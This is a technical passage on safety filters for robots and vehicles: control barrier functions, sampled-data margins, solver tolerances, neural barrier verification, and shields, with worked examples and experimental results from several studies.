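The 2024 version learned from 16,808 simulated runs, each with one obstacle. Kim and colleagues tested it on a wheeled robot from 108 starting states in each of two environments. The robot reached the goal every time, in 15.0 seconds on average in the first environment and 40.7 in the second. With low fixed coefficients, the averages were 54.4 and 129.0 seconds, and the robot collided in 10.2% and 1.9% of trials. In some of these trials, the robot started so fast that it was outside the inner safe set for the low coefficients, so a lower coefficient is not always safer.

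The 2026 tests covered more machines, with 100 trials each. A trial failed if the machine collided with something or the optimization program had no solution, and the times are averages over successful trials only. The wheeled robot moved among fixed obstacles and the car among moving ones.

| Choice of coefficients | Robot: failures | Robot: time | Car: failures | Car: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
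| Fixed, low | 0% | 31.1 s | 0% | 19.9 s |
| Fixed, high | 39% | 10.3 s | 84% | 4.2 s |
| Chosen by the quadratic program | 39% | 32.3 s | 21% | 5.2 s |
| BarrierNet | 60% | 8.1 s | 75% | 4.0 s |
| Learned predictor with checks | 0% | 10.8 s | 1% | 9.8 s |

BarrierNet's theorem assumes that the program has a solution, so the high failure rates don't contradict it. The comparison on the wheeled robot gives the learned predictor an advantage, because its filter plans several steps ahead and BarrierNet's does not. On the car, both methods used a one-step quadratic program, and the difference was just as large. With low fixed coefficients, the filter never failed on the car, but the car reached its goal in only 85% of trials.

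How the networks represent obstacles also mattered. The same method failed in 11% of the robot trials when the encoding included only the closest obstacles.

In a simulated landing of an aircraft with both rotors and wings, the method kept the coefficients low while the aircraft flew at about 20 m/s and raised them as it slowed. The aircraft landed in about 10 seconds, compared with 13.5 seconds with low fixed coefficients. With high fixed coefficients, it hit an obstacle.

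Zero failures in 100 trials is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 3%. All the 2026 results come from simulation, and Kim and colleagues say that real machines will require further work on sensor errors, unmodelled dynamics and computing delays.

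## Differences between the theorem and the running program

Even when every state has a permitted action, any filter that runs on a computer differs from the one in the invariance theorem. Its action may change abruptly from one state to the next. It might compute that action only ten or a hundred times a second, using a solver that stops when its answer is close enough and occasionally returns no answer. These differences are often small, but training can make them larger.

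### Actions that change too fast

The theorem needs a Lipschitz continuous controller. A quadratic program can fail to provide one even if its cost and constraints vary smoothly with the state. The standard counterexample comes from the mathematician Robinson, and Agrawal, Lee and Panagou (2025), in *Reformulations of Quadratic Programs for Lipschitz Continuity*, give a version with only two actions:

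minimize u₁² + u₂², subject to u₁ ≥ 1 and u₁ + x₁·u₂ ≥ 1 + x₂.

If x₂ is zero or negative, the solution (u₁, u₂) is (1, 0). If x₂ is positive but no larger than x₁²/2, the solution is (1, x₂/x₁). When x₁ = 0.1, raising x₂ from 0 to 0.005 raises u₂ from 0 to 0.05, ten times as much. At x₁ = 0.001 the factor is 1,000. The factor, 1/x₁, grows without limit as x₁ approaches zero, so the solution has no Lipschitz constant near x₁ = 0.

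The trouble arises because the boundaries of the two constraints are almost parallel near x₁ = 0, so a small shift in one moves their intersection a long way.

Robinson's program still satisfies Slater's condition, which requires some action to meet every constraint with room to spare. For example, the action (2 + |x₂|, 0) does so. Mestres, Allibhoy and Cortés (2023) show in *Regularity Properties of Optimization-Based Controllers* that, when the cost and constraints are smooth, this condition makes the controller continuous, so the equation of motion has at least one solution. If the action is a single number, as in car-following, the quadratic program's solution is also locally Lipschitz.

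With several actions, the equation of motion can have more than one solution, and some of them may leave the safe set. In an example that Mestres and colleagues build from Robinson's program, x₁ grows at the constant rate 1/2, x₂ grows at the rate given by one of the actions, and the safe set is x₂ ≤ 0. That action is zero everywhere in the safe set, so the system passes Nagumo's test. From the origin, one solution stays at x₂ = 0 forever. Another follows x₂ = t²/8 and leaves immediately. (They use the original program, which has four actions, but both paths also solve the two-action version with u₂ as the rate.)

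A stronger barrier condition rules this out. If the inequality holds inside the safe set and in an open region around it, and the controller is continuous, then every solution that starts in the set stays there. The example does not meet this condition because x₂ keeps rising just outside the set.

Without Slater's condition, the controller can jump. For example, minimizing ½u² − 2u subject to x·u ≤ 0 gives u = 2 for x ≤ 0 and u = 0 for x > 0. Mestres and colleagues also have a theorem for such controllers, using a broader notion of solution. Roughly, the theorem requires that, just outside the safe set, h does not decrease along any velocity the controller produces in neighbouring states, or along any mixture of those velocities.

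Which of these results apply to a trained filter depends on what training changes. With relative degree one, the rate coefficient appears only on the right-hand side of the constraint, so changing it cannot make two boundaries parallel. But if a network changes the coefficient sharply between neighbouring states, the action will still change sharply. Training h, or letting a network output the constraint matrix, rotates the boundaries and can make them nearly parallel in states where they weren't before.

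Agrawal and colleagues restore Lipschitz continuity regardless of the angles between the constraints. The designer must already know one permitted action for every state, and this action must be bounded and Lipschitz as a function of the state. The filter measures the distance r from the known action to the nearest constraint boundary. Every action within r of the known one is permitted, and the filter picks the one closest to the proposed action. A short formula computes this choice, so the filter needs no solver. In the two-action example, with (2 + |x₂|, 0) as the known action, raising x₂ from 0 to 0.005 at x₁ = 0.1 changes the action by 0.005 instead of 0.05.

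A drawback is that the filter ignores permitted actions outside the ball of radius r around the known action. If a car's known action is full braking, it lies on the edge of what the brakes can do, so r is zero and the car always brakes fully. A better choice is the analytic centre, the action that maximizes the product of the distances to all the boundaries. It is locally Lipschitz if the constraints are smooth, the permitted set is bounded and Slater's condition holds. It could also serve as the interior point for the gauge map, whose usual centre can jump.

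*Safety-Critical Control with Guaranteed Lipschitz Continuity via Filtered Control Barrier Functions* (2025) instead passes the action through an auxiliary dynamic system that smooths it over time. The proof assumes that a Lipschitz input to this system always exists, which shifts part of the regularity problem from the action to that input.

### Actions held between updates

When a computer holds an action constant between updates, the motion has only one solution, even if the action jumps at the next update. But Breeden, Garg and Panagou (2021) point out in *Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems* that checking the barrier condition only at the updates is not sufficient for safety.

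The robot drives towards a wall at speed u, its distance from the wall is h, and the filter enforces u ≤ p·h. In continuous time, the robot is safe with both p = 5 and p = 12, but the running program updates the filter only every 0.1 seconds. If the robot is 1 m away and p = 5, it may drive at up to 5 m/s, so it covers at most half the remaining distance in each step and never reaches the wall. If p = 12, it may drive at up to 12 m/s, and at that speed it hits the wall after 0.083 seconds, before the next update. Training that rewards speed can push p above 10, where the guarantee no longer holds for this robot.

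Even with a cap on p, h can become negative if dh/dt changes during a step. Suppose the rear car in the car-following example is exactly on the boundary, h = 0, at 12.4 m/s behind a front car at 16 m/s. The filter allows an acceleration of 2 m/s². Over a 0.1-second step, dh/dt falls from 0 to −0.2 m/s, and h ends at −1 cm. If the filter updated only once per second, h would end the step at −1 m.

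The usual remedy is a margin in the constraint. Let T be the time between updates and η the fastest rate at which dh/dt can fall during a step. The best-performing condition that Breeden and colleagues derive is, for safe sets with h ≥ 0,

dh/dt ≥ −p·h + ½·T·η, with 0 < p ≤ 1/T.

If h_k is the value at the last update, then τ seconds later

h ≥ (1 − pτ)·h_k + ½·η·τ·(T − τ),

and neither term can be negative before the next update. If the car can accelerate at no more than 2 m/s² and the front car holds its speed, η is 2 and the margin is 0.1 m/s. The filter then allows 1.94 m/s² instead of 2, and h stays above zero for the rest of the step. If the front car might brake at 6 m/s², η is 8 and the margin grows to 0.4 m/s.

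This safety proof for the sampled system requires only that the inequality holds at every update. The controller does not have to be Lipschitz, although an action that jumps back and forth is still hard on the motors.

Other, larger margins keep the continuous-time condition true throughout each step. Their standard formula grows with p, so training that raises p would require a new margin. Breeden and colleagues compared the conditions on a simulated wheeled robot with updates every 0.1 seconds. The margin for their best condition shrank the safe set by as little as 0.013 units of h. The reduction was at least 0.53 for two of the others and about 10⁴² for an earlier published formula, which is valid but useless. The robot got through a corridor 0.3 units wide only with the best condition.

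*Zero-Order Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems* (2024) adds a similar buffer to a condition on the model's predicted value of h at the next update. Without a margin, a designer can still get a weaker guarantee. *Sample-and-Hold Safety with Control Barrier Functions* (2023) proves that a slightly larger set is invariant if the sampling error is small enough. This would be consistent with the headway dip in BarrierNet's merging test.

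### Margins need room

Adding a margin can leave the filter with no permitted action. This happens with the barrier function H from the previous section, which accounted for the brake limit. When the car is on the boundary H = 0 and moving faster than 25 m/s, full braking keeps H constant and every other action lowers it. Full braking is therefore the only action that satisfies the continuous-time condition, and adding any positive margin rules it out too.

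The designer can make room for a sampling margin by building H for weaker brakes than the car has. If the brakes deliver 5 m/s² and H assumes 4.5, full braking raises H at a rate of at least 0.9 m/s in every state where the assumptions of a 30 m/s speed limit and a steady front car still hold. That is well above the margin of about 0.14 m/s that is enough for updates every 0.1 seconds. At 30 m/s, the car then has to stay 3.9 m from the original limit instead of 2.5 m. The guarantee again covers every value of p that training can choose, now up to 1/T.

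Computing time needs room as well. Ogri, Owolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Compute-Constrained Safety Filters with Neuromorphic Event Triggering*, consider linear systems in which a new action takes effect T seconds after the computer starts to work on it. Until then the old action stays in force, and by the time the new one arrives the state has moved. Let a and b bound how fast the constraint can deteriorate under the old and the new action. The margin δ must satisfy

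(a + b)·T + κ < δ < δ_feas,

where κ is a small design parameter and δ_feas is the largest margin that still leaves a permitted action in every safe state. If the left side exceeds the right, no margin works, and the designer needs a faster computer or a different barrier function.

Training the rate coefficient p can close this window. The constraint contains p·h, so a larger p lets h approach zero faster, which increases a and b. On the boundary p·h is zero, so raising p cannot lift δ_feas above its value there.

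### Solvers that stop early

Many solvers improve an answer step by step and stop once the remaining errors are below a tolerance. *OSQP* (2017), the solver in the simulations of Breeden and colleagues, accepts an answer u for constraints on Au only if the largest constraint error is at most about

ε_abs + ε_rel · (largest entry of Au).

The designer sets ε_abs and ε_rel. *ODYN* (2026), a recent solver for robotics, uses the same kind of rule.

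The relative part of the tolerance can allow large errors when constraints have different scales. Suppose the action is a braking force, one constraint limits it to 5,000 newtons, and another is a barrier condition in metres per second. With ε_rel = 0.001, the rule allows an error of 5 in both during full braking. Five newtons is negligible, but 5 m/s is a large error in the barrier condition. The solver's error will usually be smaller than the rule allows, but a proof can't rely on that. The designer should choose units that give all the constraints a similar size, or set ε_rel to zero.

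An error of ε in the barrier condition weakens the guarantee to h ≥ −ε/p, as a slack variable of the same size would. For ε = 0.01 m/s, the system may go 1 cm past the boundary with p = 1 and 10 cm with p = 0.1, so here training does more harm by lowering p than by raising it. A margin of ε also fixes this, because if the program enforces dh/dt ≥ −p·h + ε, an answer that is wrong by at most ε still satisfies the original condition. This margin is added to the one for sampling.

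The argument works only if the solver reaches its tolerance. A layer that stops after a fixed number of iterations, like Πnet, may not reach it. If every iteration halves the error, ten iterations reduce an initial error of 1 to about 0.001, but an initial error of 100 only to about 0.1. Training can increase the initial error by moving the network's raw outputs further from the permitted set, and the loss may not penalize that as long as the corrected outputs look good. An error measured halfway through training therefore doesn't bound the error for the final weights. It helps to run more iterations after training than during it, and Πnet has separate settings for the two. The same caution applies to the filter that Yin and colleagues trained with about ten solver iterations.

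Some algorithms produce answers that are safe at every stage. *ROTEC* (2022), a method for machines with little computing power, tightens each constraint by a small amount 1/β, then moves toward the best answer through a series of answers that all satisfy the original constraints. Stopping early therefore reduces performance but keeps the answer safe. Ogri and colleagues assume a solver of this type. In their analysis, an unfinished answer whose cost is within ε of the minimum still meets the tightened constraint and differs from the best action by at most √(2ε). A solver that uses OSQP's stopping rule does not meet this assumption, because the rule allows constraint errors.

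A safety filter with few constraints may not need an iterative solver. *Exactness Certificates for Closed-Form CBF Safety-Filter Projections* (2026) first corrects the proposed action with a formula that turns every violated inequality into an equality. It then checks whether the result is the nearest action that satisfies all the constraints. If not, a finite search finds the exact answer. In a simulation with two obstacles, this method matched the standard quadratic program to numerical precision and took less time.

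For safety, the filter only needs to check that the solver's answer satisfies the inequalities, since a permitted action is safe even if another one is closer to the proposal. Any filter can do this check because it takes only a few multiplications.

### Matrices that break the solver

Nearly parallel constraints can also make the solver itself fail. This is a particular risk when a network outputs the constraint matrix, because some inputs may then produce a matrix that is singular or almost singular. The solver divides by a number close to zero and returns the computer's marker for an undefined result. Wong, Kinsey and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond NaN*, studied these failures in three domains:

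- an artificial task of assigning inputs to bins, with learned constraints;
- small jigsaw Sudoku puzzles, in which the network reads the irregular regions from an image and turns them into equations;
- speed planning for a car, in which the network reads a traffic sign and outputs equations for the target speed and acceleration.

A deliberate search found inputs that broke the solver in at least 98% of attempts in every domain. Ordinary Sudoku is not exposed to this problem because its rules, and therefore its constraint matrix, are the same for every puzzle. A barrier filter that computes its constraint matrix from a fixed h and a fixed model is not exposed either.

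The speed planner also failed without any attacker. With one common type of network unit, only 12.8% of the undefended training runs succeeded. In that setting, 38.6% of the outputs, averaged over all the models, violated the planner's constraints, although the researchers had explicitly required the speed not to be negative. Wong and colleagues describe a fault that can cause such errors. When the constraints contradicted one another, the solver returned an ordinary-looking number without a warning. This is more dangerous than an undefined result, which a program can detect.

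Their defence targets the undefined results. It limits the matrix's condition number, the ratio of its largest singular value σ_max to its smallest. Singular values measure how strongly a matrix stretches vectors in different directions, and a singular matrix has at least one that is zero. The defence computes them all, raises any that are below σ_max/B to that value, and reassembles the matrix. B is a limit that the designer chooses. (The printed algorithm takes the smaller of the two values where it should take the larger, but the text describes the step correctly.)

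With limits between 2 and 200, the search no longer found any input that broke the solver. The defence often improved training too. With a smoother type of unit, the speed planner's average test loss fell from 7,929 to 6.6 at B = 2, although a few runs with very high losses probably account for most of the 7,929. In one version of the assignment task, three of the four limits made the results worse.

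For the altered matrix A′ and its solution x′, Wong and colleagues prove two bounds:

‖A′ − A‖ ≤ σ_max/B and ‖x* − x′‖/‖x′‖ ≤ κ/B,

where x* is a solution of the original equations and κ is the original condition number. The second bound is weakest exactly when the defence is most needed, since κ is infinite for a singular matrix.

The defence therefore does not preserve the original constraint. Suppose the network outputs two equations, one that sets the target speed to 10 m/s and one that reads 0.001·a = −0.005, so that the car must brake at 5 m/s². The singular values are 1 and 0.001. With B = 100, the defence raises the smaller one to 0.01. The second equation becomes 0.01·a = −0.005, and the car brakes at only 0.5 m/s². The solver returns no error. Multiplying the second equation by 1,000 beforehand would have made the defence unnecessary here without changing the equation's meaning.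 Rescaling does not help when two constraints are nearly parallel.

The first bound is more useful for safety because it implies that x′ violates the original equations by at most σ_max·‖x′‖/B. The same calculation works for inequalities, where a margin of that size would offset the change. With σ_max = 2, actions no larger than 6 and B = 200, the margin would be 0.06. Such a margin is meaningful only if the constraint has fixed units, like a barrier condition in metres per second. If the network can scale the constraint freely, as in the braking example, a tiny violation can correspond to a large loss of braking.

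It is safer to keep the designer's safety constraints out of the altered matrix, apply the defence only to the learned constraints, and check the final action against the designer's constraints as written. The program then needs a backup for when the check fails. Wong and colleagues argue that a fixed default won't work for driving, because the safest action depends on the traffic. A backup that depends on the state can work, such as the last good plan of a predictive safety filter or the known permitted action that Agrawal and colleagues require.

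## Barrier functions and filters learned from data

In the filters described so far, an engineer usually wrote the barrier function h, and training adjusted the filter's other parameters. For many machines, nobody can write a good h by hand, so researchers train a neural network to represent it, or train the filter's constraints directly. The network's weights then determine which states count as safe, so a safety proof applies only to the weights it was computed for.

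### Training on sampled states

The training algorithm draws many states at random and labels each one as failed or not. It then minimizes a loss that penalizes three kinds of violation:

- a state that has not failed but has h < 0;
- a failed state with h ≥ 0;
- a state that has not failed, but where no permitted action satisfies dh/dt ≥ −p·h.

In *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025) use a smooth version of this loss. They put extra weight on the failed states with the highest h, and they add the barrier condition only after the network has learned to tell failed states from the rest.

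The penalties can conflict. If a car is too close to a wall to stop but has not hit it yet, the first penalty pushes h up and the barrier condition pushes it down.

A small example shows what zero loss leaves open. Suppose a balancing machine has tilt x, which grows at the rate x unless a motor pushes back:

dx/dt = x + u, with u between −0.6 and 0.6.

The machine fails at a tilt of 1 to either side. The motor can hold any tilt up to 0.6, but beyond that the machine falls. Suppose training returns h = 1 − x², which a network with a single squaring unit could represent, and p = 1. For positive tilts the best action is u = −0.6, and the barrier condition becomes c(x) ≥ 0 with

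c(x) = −2x² + 1.2x + (1 − x²).

The first term comes from the machine's own motion, the second from the motor and the third from p·h. At tilts of 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, c is 1, 1.11, 0.85 and 0.21. If the samples include only these tilts and some failed states, the loss is zero. But at a tilt of 0.9, c is −0.35, and the machine will fall whatever the motor does. More samples would narrow the gaps, but they prove nothing about the states in between without a bound on how fast c can change.

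### Bounding whole intervals

A verifier computes bounds that hold for every state in a region. For tilts from 0.875 to 1, the three terms of c are at most −1.53, 1.2 and 0.23, so c is at most −0.10. Every tilt in that interval is therefore a counterexample. The verifier returns one or more of them, and training continues with these states added to the samples.

Suppose training now returns h = 0.25 − x², so the safe set includes tilts up to 0.5. The verifier takes the lowest possible value of each term over an interval and adds these values. If the sum is negative, it splits the interval in half.

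| Tilts | Own motion | Motor | p·h | Lower bound on c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 0 to 0.25 | −0.125 | 0 | 0.188 | 0.063 |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.3 | 0 | −0.2 |
| 0.25 to 0.375 | −0.281 | 0.3 | 0.109 | 0.128 |
| 0.375 to 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.45 | 0 | −0.05 |
| 0.375 to 0.4375 | −0.383 | 0.45 | 0.059 | 0.126 |
| 0.4375 to 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.525 | 0 | 0.025 |

Four intervals with positive bounds cover the whole range, which proves the condition for all positive tilts in the safe set and, by symmetry, for the negative ones. The proof also covers every p above 1, because a larger p only raises p·h, but it does not cover a different h. If further training changes the 0.25 in h to 0.4, the safe set extends to a tilt of 0.63, which the motor cannot hold.

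The first bound in the table is so poor because it combines the worst motion, at a tilt of 0.5, with the worst motor effect, at a tilt of 0. Linear bounds avoid this by keeping x in the formula. Between 0 and 0.5, x² is at most 0.5x, so

c(x) ≥ 0.25 − 0.3x ≥ 0.1,

and the proof needs no splitting at all.

For a real network, the verifier computes such linear bounds layer by layer. The barrier condition also contains the gradient of h, which by the chain rule is a product of the layers' weights and the slopes of their units. For example, if the input of a tanh unit lies between 0 and 0.5, its slope lies between 0.79 and 1. Vertovec and colleagues bound these slopes, bound the products with standard linear inequalities, and replace the dynamics with a tangent plus an error bound.

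*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes a general verifier that works in a similar way. It first uses gradient descent to look for a counterexample, then bounds the whole box of states at once, and splits the box only if that fails. A graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of boxes in parallel. Because the condition is linear in the action, the verifier only has to check the corners of the permitted set of actions. If time runs out, it returns "unknown", with neither a proof nor a counterexample.

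The box must contain the entire learned safe set, as Li and colleagues require. Suppose we verify only tilts up to 0.5 and training returns h = 1 everywhere. The box contains no failed states and h never falls, so every check passes, but the machine can still tilt out of the box and fail. The formula that Vertovec and colleagues check does not include this requirement. If the learned set reaches the edge of their box, the designer must also show that the system cannot leave the box there.

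### How large a network can be

Vertovec and colleagues divide the state space into simplices (triangles in two dimensions and their counterparts in higher dimensions). If the check on a simplex is inconclusive, they split it along its longest edge. They tested the method on six systems with two to four state variables and compared it with dReal, a general solver for nonlinear formulas.

| Units per hidden layer | Regions examined | Time | dReal |
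|---|---|---|---|
| 64, 64 | 1,432 | 1.7 s | 635 s |
| 64, 64 | 3,554 | 5.8 s | 1,820 s |
| 64, 64 | 25,446 | 25 s | Timed out |
| 128, 256, 128 | 9,142 | 145 s | Timed out |
| 64, 64, 8 | 4,608 | 5.9 s | No comparison |
| 64, 64 | 3,026,098 | 2,147 s | No comparison |

The method verified the condition over the whole box in all six cases, on a desktop computer with a modest graphics card. Where both methods finished, it was more than 300 times faster than the other. The longest run took 36 minutes for one of the smaller networks, because it required three million regions, so network size is not the only limit. The number of state variables also matters, because halving a box along every axis gives 4 pieces with two variables and 4,096 with twelve. A walking robot has many more than twelve.

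### When zero loss is the proof

Training and verification usually alternate, and each new network requires a new check. Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues (2026), in *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems*, combine them by computing the loss from bounds on whole sets. With the signs that we have used for h, the loss penalizes

- the highest possible h over all failed states, if it is not negative;
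- the lowest possible h over all starting states, if it is negative;
- the lowest possible dh/dt over regions that cover the surface h = 0, if it is not positive.

If all three penalties are zero, no path from a starting state can reach a failed state. The surface h = 0 moves with every update, so the algorithm has to enclose it again each time. To do this, the algorithm repeatedly splits the box of states and discards the pieces where h cannot be zero.

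A valid function can have a positive loss. In the tilt example, h = 0.25 − x² satisfies the barrier condition, but a loss computed from the first row of the table would be 0.5. Tighter bounds or more splitting would reduce the loss to zero.

The proof applies only to the weights for which the algorithm computed the loss, but the algorithm as printed updates the weights once more before it stops. With plain gradient descent, this update changes nothing because the gradient is zero. The experiments use Adam, an optimizer that carries over part of the earlier gradients, so the last update could still change the weights. An implementation should therefore return the weights from before that update.

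Kranzlmüller and colleagues tested 13 systems with two to nine state variables. Training produced a valid certificate from all ten random starting points for every system, and the average times ranged from 0.5 to 19 seconds. FOSSIL, a tool that alternates between training and verification, was slower on nine of the systems, although it ran on a newer processor. Some of the results are:

| System | Trained network | Set-based training | FOSSIL | FOSSIL success |
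|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, 4 variables | One linear layer | 0.5 s | 9.9 s | 100% |
| Linear, 8 variables | One linear layer | 1.0 s | 47.7 s | 80% |
| Polynomial, 3 variables | One hidden layer | 2.1 s | 0.5 s | 100% |
| Exponential and sine terms, 2 variables | Two hidden layers | 19.0 s | 0.1 s | 100% |
| Sine terms, 9 variables | One linear layer | 1.1 s | 1.6 s | 100% |

For every system with more than three variables, the network was a single linear layer, so the boundary it learned is flat. The nine-variable certificate consists of ten numbers. Deeper networks were harder to train. On the four-variable linear system, training succeeded in 40% to 90% of runs with one hidden layer, depending on the splitting, and in 30% to 50% with two.

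Some of the systems also leave the box quickly. In the nine-variable system, the first variable rises at a rate of about 1 and the box is 0.6 wide, so the state leaves within about 0.6 seconds, and the certificate does not cover what happens afterwards.

None of these systems has a control input, so the certificates prove that a fixed system is safe, such as a machine running a finished policy. A filter needs a function that works for any policy, so the bounds must include the best permitted action, as they do in the work of Vertovec and colleagues. Kranzlmüller and colleagues do not test this extension.

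### A filter trained without a model

The trained quadratic program of Yin and colleagues does not need an explicit h. It takes its form from the predictive safety filter for linear systems. If y is the list of planned actions and x the current state, the constraints are

Hy + Wx + b ≥ 0.

Yin and colleagues learn the parameters H, W and b by reinforcement learning. For a simulated cart that balances a pole, the program has 4 variables and 30 constraints, so training adjusts 270 numbers. Training does not change the program's objective, which is to keep the first action close to the one the policy proposes.

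Each solver iteration multiplies by a matrix and then replaces negative numbers with zero, as an ordinary network layer does. Ten iterations therefore behave like ten layers, and the gradient can pass through them before the solver has converged. The reward includes a fixed penalty for each violation, a bonus for each time step survived, and a penalty for ending an episode early. The last two keep the filter from learning to end episodes early to avoid later penalties.

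In the tests, the proposals came from a standard controller with random noise added. The table shows the percentage of time steps with a violation when the cart had to hold the pole near a fixed position, across 100 episodes at each noise level.

| Filter | Mean noise 5 | Mean noise 8 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.67% | 85.31% |
| Predictive filter with a model | 0% | Solver failed |
| Ordinary trained network | 7.37% | 9.56% |
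| Trained quadratic program | 0% | 0% |

The trained program also had no violations on the other two test systems, and on the cart it required about one thirty-sixth of the predictive filter's computation. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the predictive filter, which used a linear approximation of the cart while the simulation used the nonlinear equations. The test also counted the filter as failed when its solver found no plan, whereas the filter Wabersich and Zeilinger proposed would have followed the rest of its last good plan.

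### What the certificate needs

A system with one variable shows how the worst-case search after training works. Suppose x changes to x + u in each step and must stay between −1 and 1. The correct upper limit on the action is u ≤ 1 − x, but training has produced

u ≤ 1.02 − 1.05x.

If the policy never proposes more than 0.6, this filter never lets x exceed 1, so tests with that policy would show no such violation however long they ran. But if x = −1 and the policy proposes 3, the filter allows u = 2.07, and x becomes 1.07. The search includes this case because it covers all states and proposals. If training lowers 1.02 to 0.95, the worst next value is exactly 1, and the filter passes the check for the upper limit.

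In the general case, the search must also solve for the filter's output for each state and proposal. Yin and colleagues therefore replace the quadratic program with its optimality conditions, as is done to derive gradients for optimization layers. One of these conditions multiplies unknowns, which makes the search nonconvex. They propose a lower bound from a convex relaxation, which can be negative even when the true minimum is not.

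A filter can pass the check and still be unsafe if the check uses the wrong dynamics. In the one-variable example, suppose the motor is 10% stronger than assumed, so x changes to x + 1.1u. From x = −1, the filter that has just passed allows u = 2, and x becomes 1.2. An engineer who knows the dynamics well enough for the check could also use them to compute an ordinary predictive filter. The trained filter's main advantages would then be its speed and the fact that its training takes whole episodes into account.

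The check assumes a fully converged solver, so its certificate would not cover the ten-iteration version used in training. Running the solver to convergence on the machine would restore the certificate, but the designer would have to remeasure the filter's performance. The designer could instead use the bounds described above to verify the ten-iteration version as an ordinary network, for proposals within a fixed range.

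The designer must also choose the right set of states. One of the test systems has a position and a velocity, both limited to between −0.5 and 0.5, and its next position is their sum. If both are 0.5, the next position is 1 whatever the filter does, so no filter can pass the check on the full box of allowed states. A filter can pass if the set is restricted to states where the sum of position and velocity is also between −0.5 and 0.5, because the actuator can always stop the system in one step. The theorem's condition covers only the next state, so a separate check must confirm that the actuator can deliver the filter's actions.

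Yin and colleagues do not report computing a certificate. For the cart, a certificate based on linear dynamics would not cover the nonlinear simulation that produced the zero violation rates.

### A humanoid near people

For machines too complex for these proofs, researchers measure how often a trained filter keeps them safe. Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *FAITH*, trained one for a humanoid robot with 29 joints that has to stay out of a protected region, such as the space around a person. A network called the critic estimates Q(x, u), the worst future intrusion into the region if the robot takes action u in state x and then behaves as safely as it can. Negative values mean that it stays outside. A second network is the filter itself, and it learns to minimize

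‖u − u_prop‖² + λ·max(0, Q(x, u) + δ),

where δ is a safety margin and λ grows large during training.

This filter always returns an action, even if the critic rates every action unsafe. In that case, an action that exactly minimizes the loss has a predicted intrusion at most D²/λ above the lowest possible, where D is the largest distance between two permitted actions. When someone pushes the robot too hard for it to stay upright, it can fall away from the person, which counts as safe in the test.

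The simulated tests covered 4,096 trajectories per task. The protected regions were flat shapes extended upwards without limit, and the robot sensed them with a simulated 64-beam laser scan. In the walking task it started at rest outside the region, and in the other task it also received a push at the start. The comparison filter used a barrier function and a simplified model in which the robot can change its velocity instantly.

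| Filter | Walking: safe | Walking: task reward | Pushed: safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.37% | 2,428 | 21.53% |
| Simplified barrier, coefficient 0 | 99.95% | 2,094 | 84.52% |
| Simplified barrier, coefficient 1 | 99.71% | 2,362 | 78.56% |
| FAITH | 99.95% | 2,365 | 85.45% |

A rate of 99.95% means that two trajectories were unsafe. If the trajectories are independent, this is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.15%, or one walk in 650, under the same conditions. In the push task, FAITH kept 38 more trajectories safe than the best simplified filter, a difference that could easily be chance. Nobody knows how many of the pushes made an intrusion unavoidable, so we cannot tell how close 85.45% is to the best possible result.

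The rates apply only to the tested combination of filter, policy and situations. A barrier theorem covers any policy, but a different policy could lead this robot into states where the critic is wrong. Some evidence suggests that the filters can work with new policies. In two simpler simulations, Zhang and colleagues trained a new policy with a previously trained filter held fixed, and at least 99.9% of trajectories were safe.

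Other tests suggest that the safety rates depend on details of training. For a point that had to stay within a fixed range, reducing the maximum λ to a quarter of its value lowered the rate from 100% to 0.01%. In a driving task, the researchers replaced the filter network with a direct search for the action, among those the critic accepted, that was closest to the proposal. The rate fell from 100% to about 97%, so the critic must have accepted some actions that led to failures.

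Zhang and colleagues say that their controller has no formal guarantee. They demonstrated it on a physical robot, with boxes in place of a person, but reported no failure statistics.

### Barrier functions on camera images

The robot arm that Nakamura and colleagues trained to lift an open bag poses a further problem, because nobody has equations for the bag or its contents. A network compresses the camera images into a list of numbers, the latent state z, and another network learns to predict how z changes. Reinforcement learning then trains a critic Q(z, u), which here is positive for safe actions, and a backup policy that chooses the safest action it can. The filter accepts an action u if

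Q(z, u) − ε ≥ α·(Q(z, u_backup) − ε), with 0 ≤ α < 1.

This has the form of a barrier condition in discrete time, and ε is a small allowance for learning errors.

The first versions of such filters intervened too late. The failure classifier jumped from "safe" to "failed" at the boundary, so the critic gave nearly all actions the same high score until the last moment. Nakamura and colleagues added a penalty on steep gradients to the classifier's loss. In a simulated car that steered from images, this cut the largest jump per time step from 1.2 to 0.17. Out of 100 runs each, 41 were safe without a filter, 97 with a filter trained without the penalty, and 100 with a filter trained with it.

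The real arm ran 20 trials from each of three starting positions. With the new filter, it never spilled the bag's contents and lifted the bag safely in 80% of trials. An older type of filter, which switches to the backup policy when the proposal looks unsafe, also prevented every spill but lifted the bag in only 38%. The new filter was therefore more useful, but the spill counts don show whether it was safer. The arm did not spill from one of the positions even without a filter, so only 40 trials tested the filter's safety. Zero spills in 40 trials is compatible with a true spill rate of up to about 7%.

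The critic also has to train on actions like those it will judge. If it trains only on the backup policy's cautious movements, it has little basis for judging the bolder ones that a task requires. In a separate test, the arm tried to lift the bag along a fixed, unsafe path. With a filter trained this way, the arm moved erratically and spilled the bag's contents in 20% of trials. Nakamura and colleagues therefore add movements from a policy that performs the task to the training data. A new policy may move differently from both, so they would have to collect new data and repeat the trials for it.

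## Shields that change during learning

A shield can replace a neural barrier function in a machine with discrete states. The original shields stay fixed once learning starts, but newer ones change along with the policy. The guarantees of these newer shields depend on what changes and what checks those changes.

### Computing a shield

The abstract model behind a shield lists every state that could follow each action. Take a car on an icy road with four states:

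| State | Driving leads to | Braking leads to |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | Clear or close | Clear |
| Close | Sliding | Clear or close |
| Sliding | Crashed | Close or crashed |
| Crashed | Crashed | Crashed |

The specification is that the car never crashes. The algorithm treats this as a game in which the controller picks the action and the environment picks the next state from the list.

1. Start with all the states that are not failures: clear, close and sliding.
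2. Remove every state in which each action might lead outside the set. Sliding goes, because both driving and braking might end in a crash.
3. Repeat until nothing changes. In the other two states, braking always leads to clear or close, so both stay.

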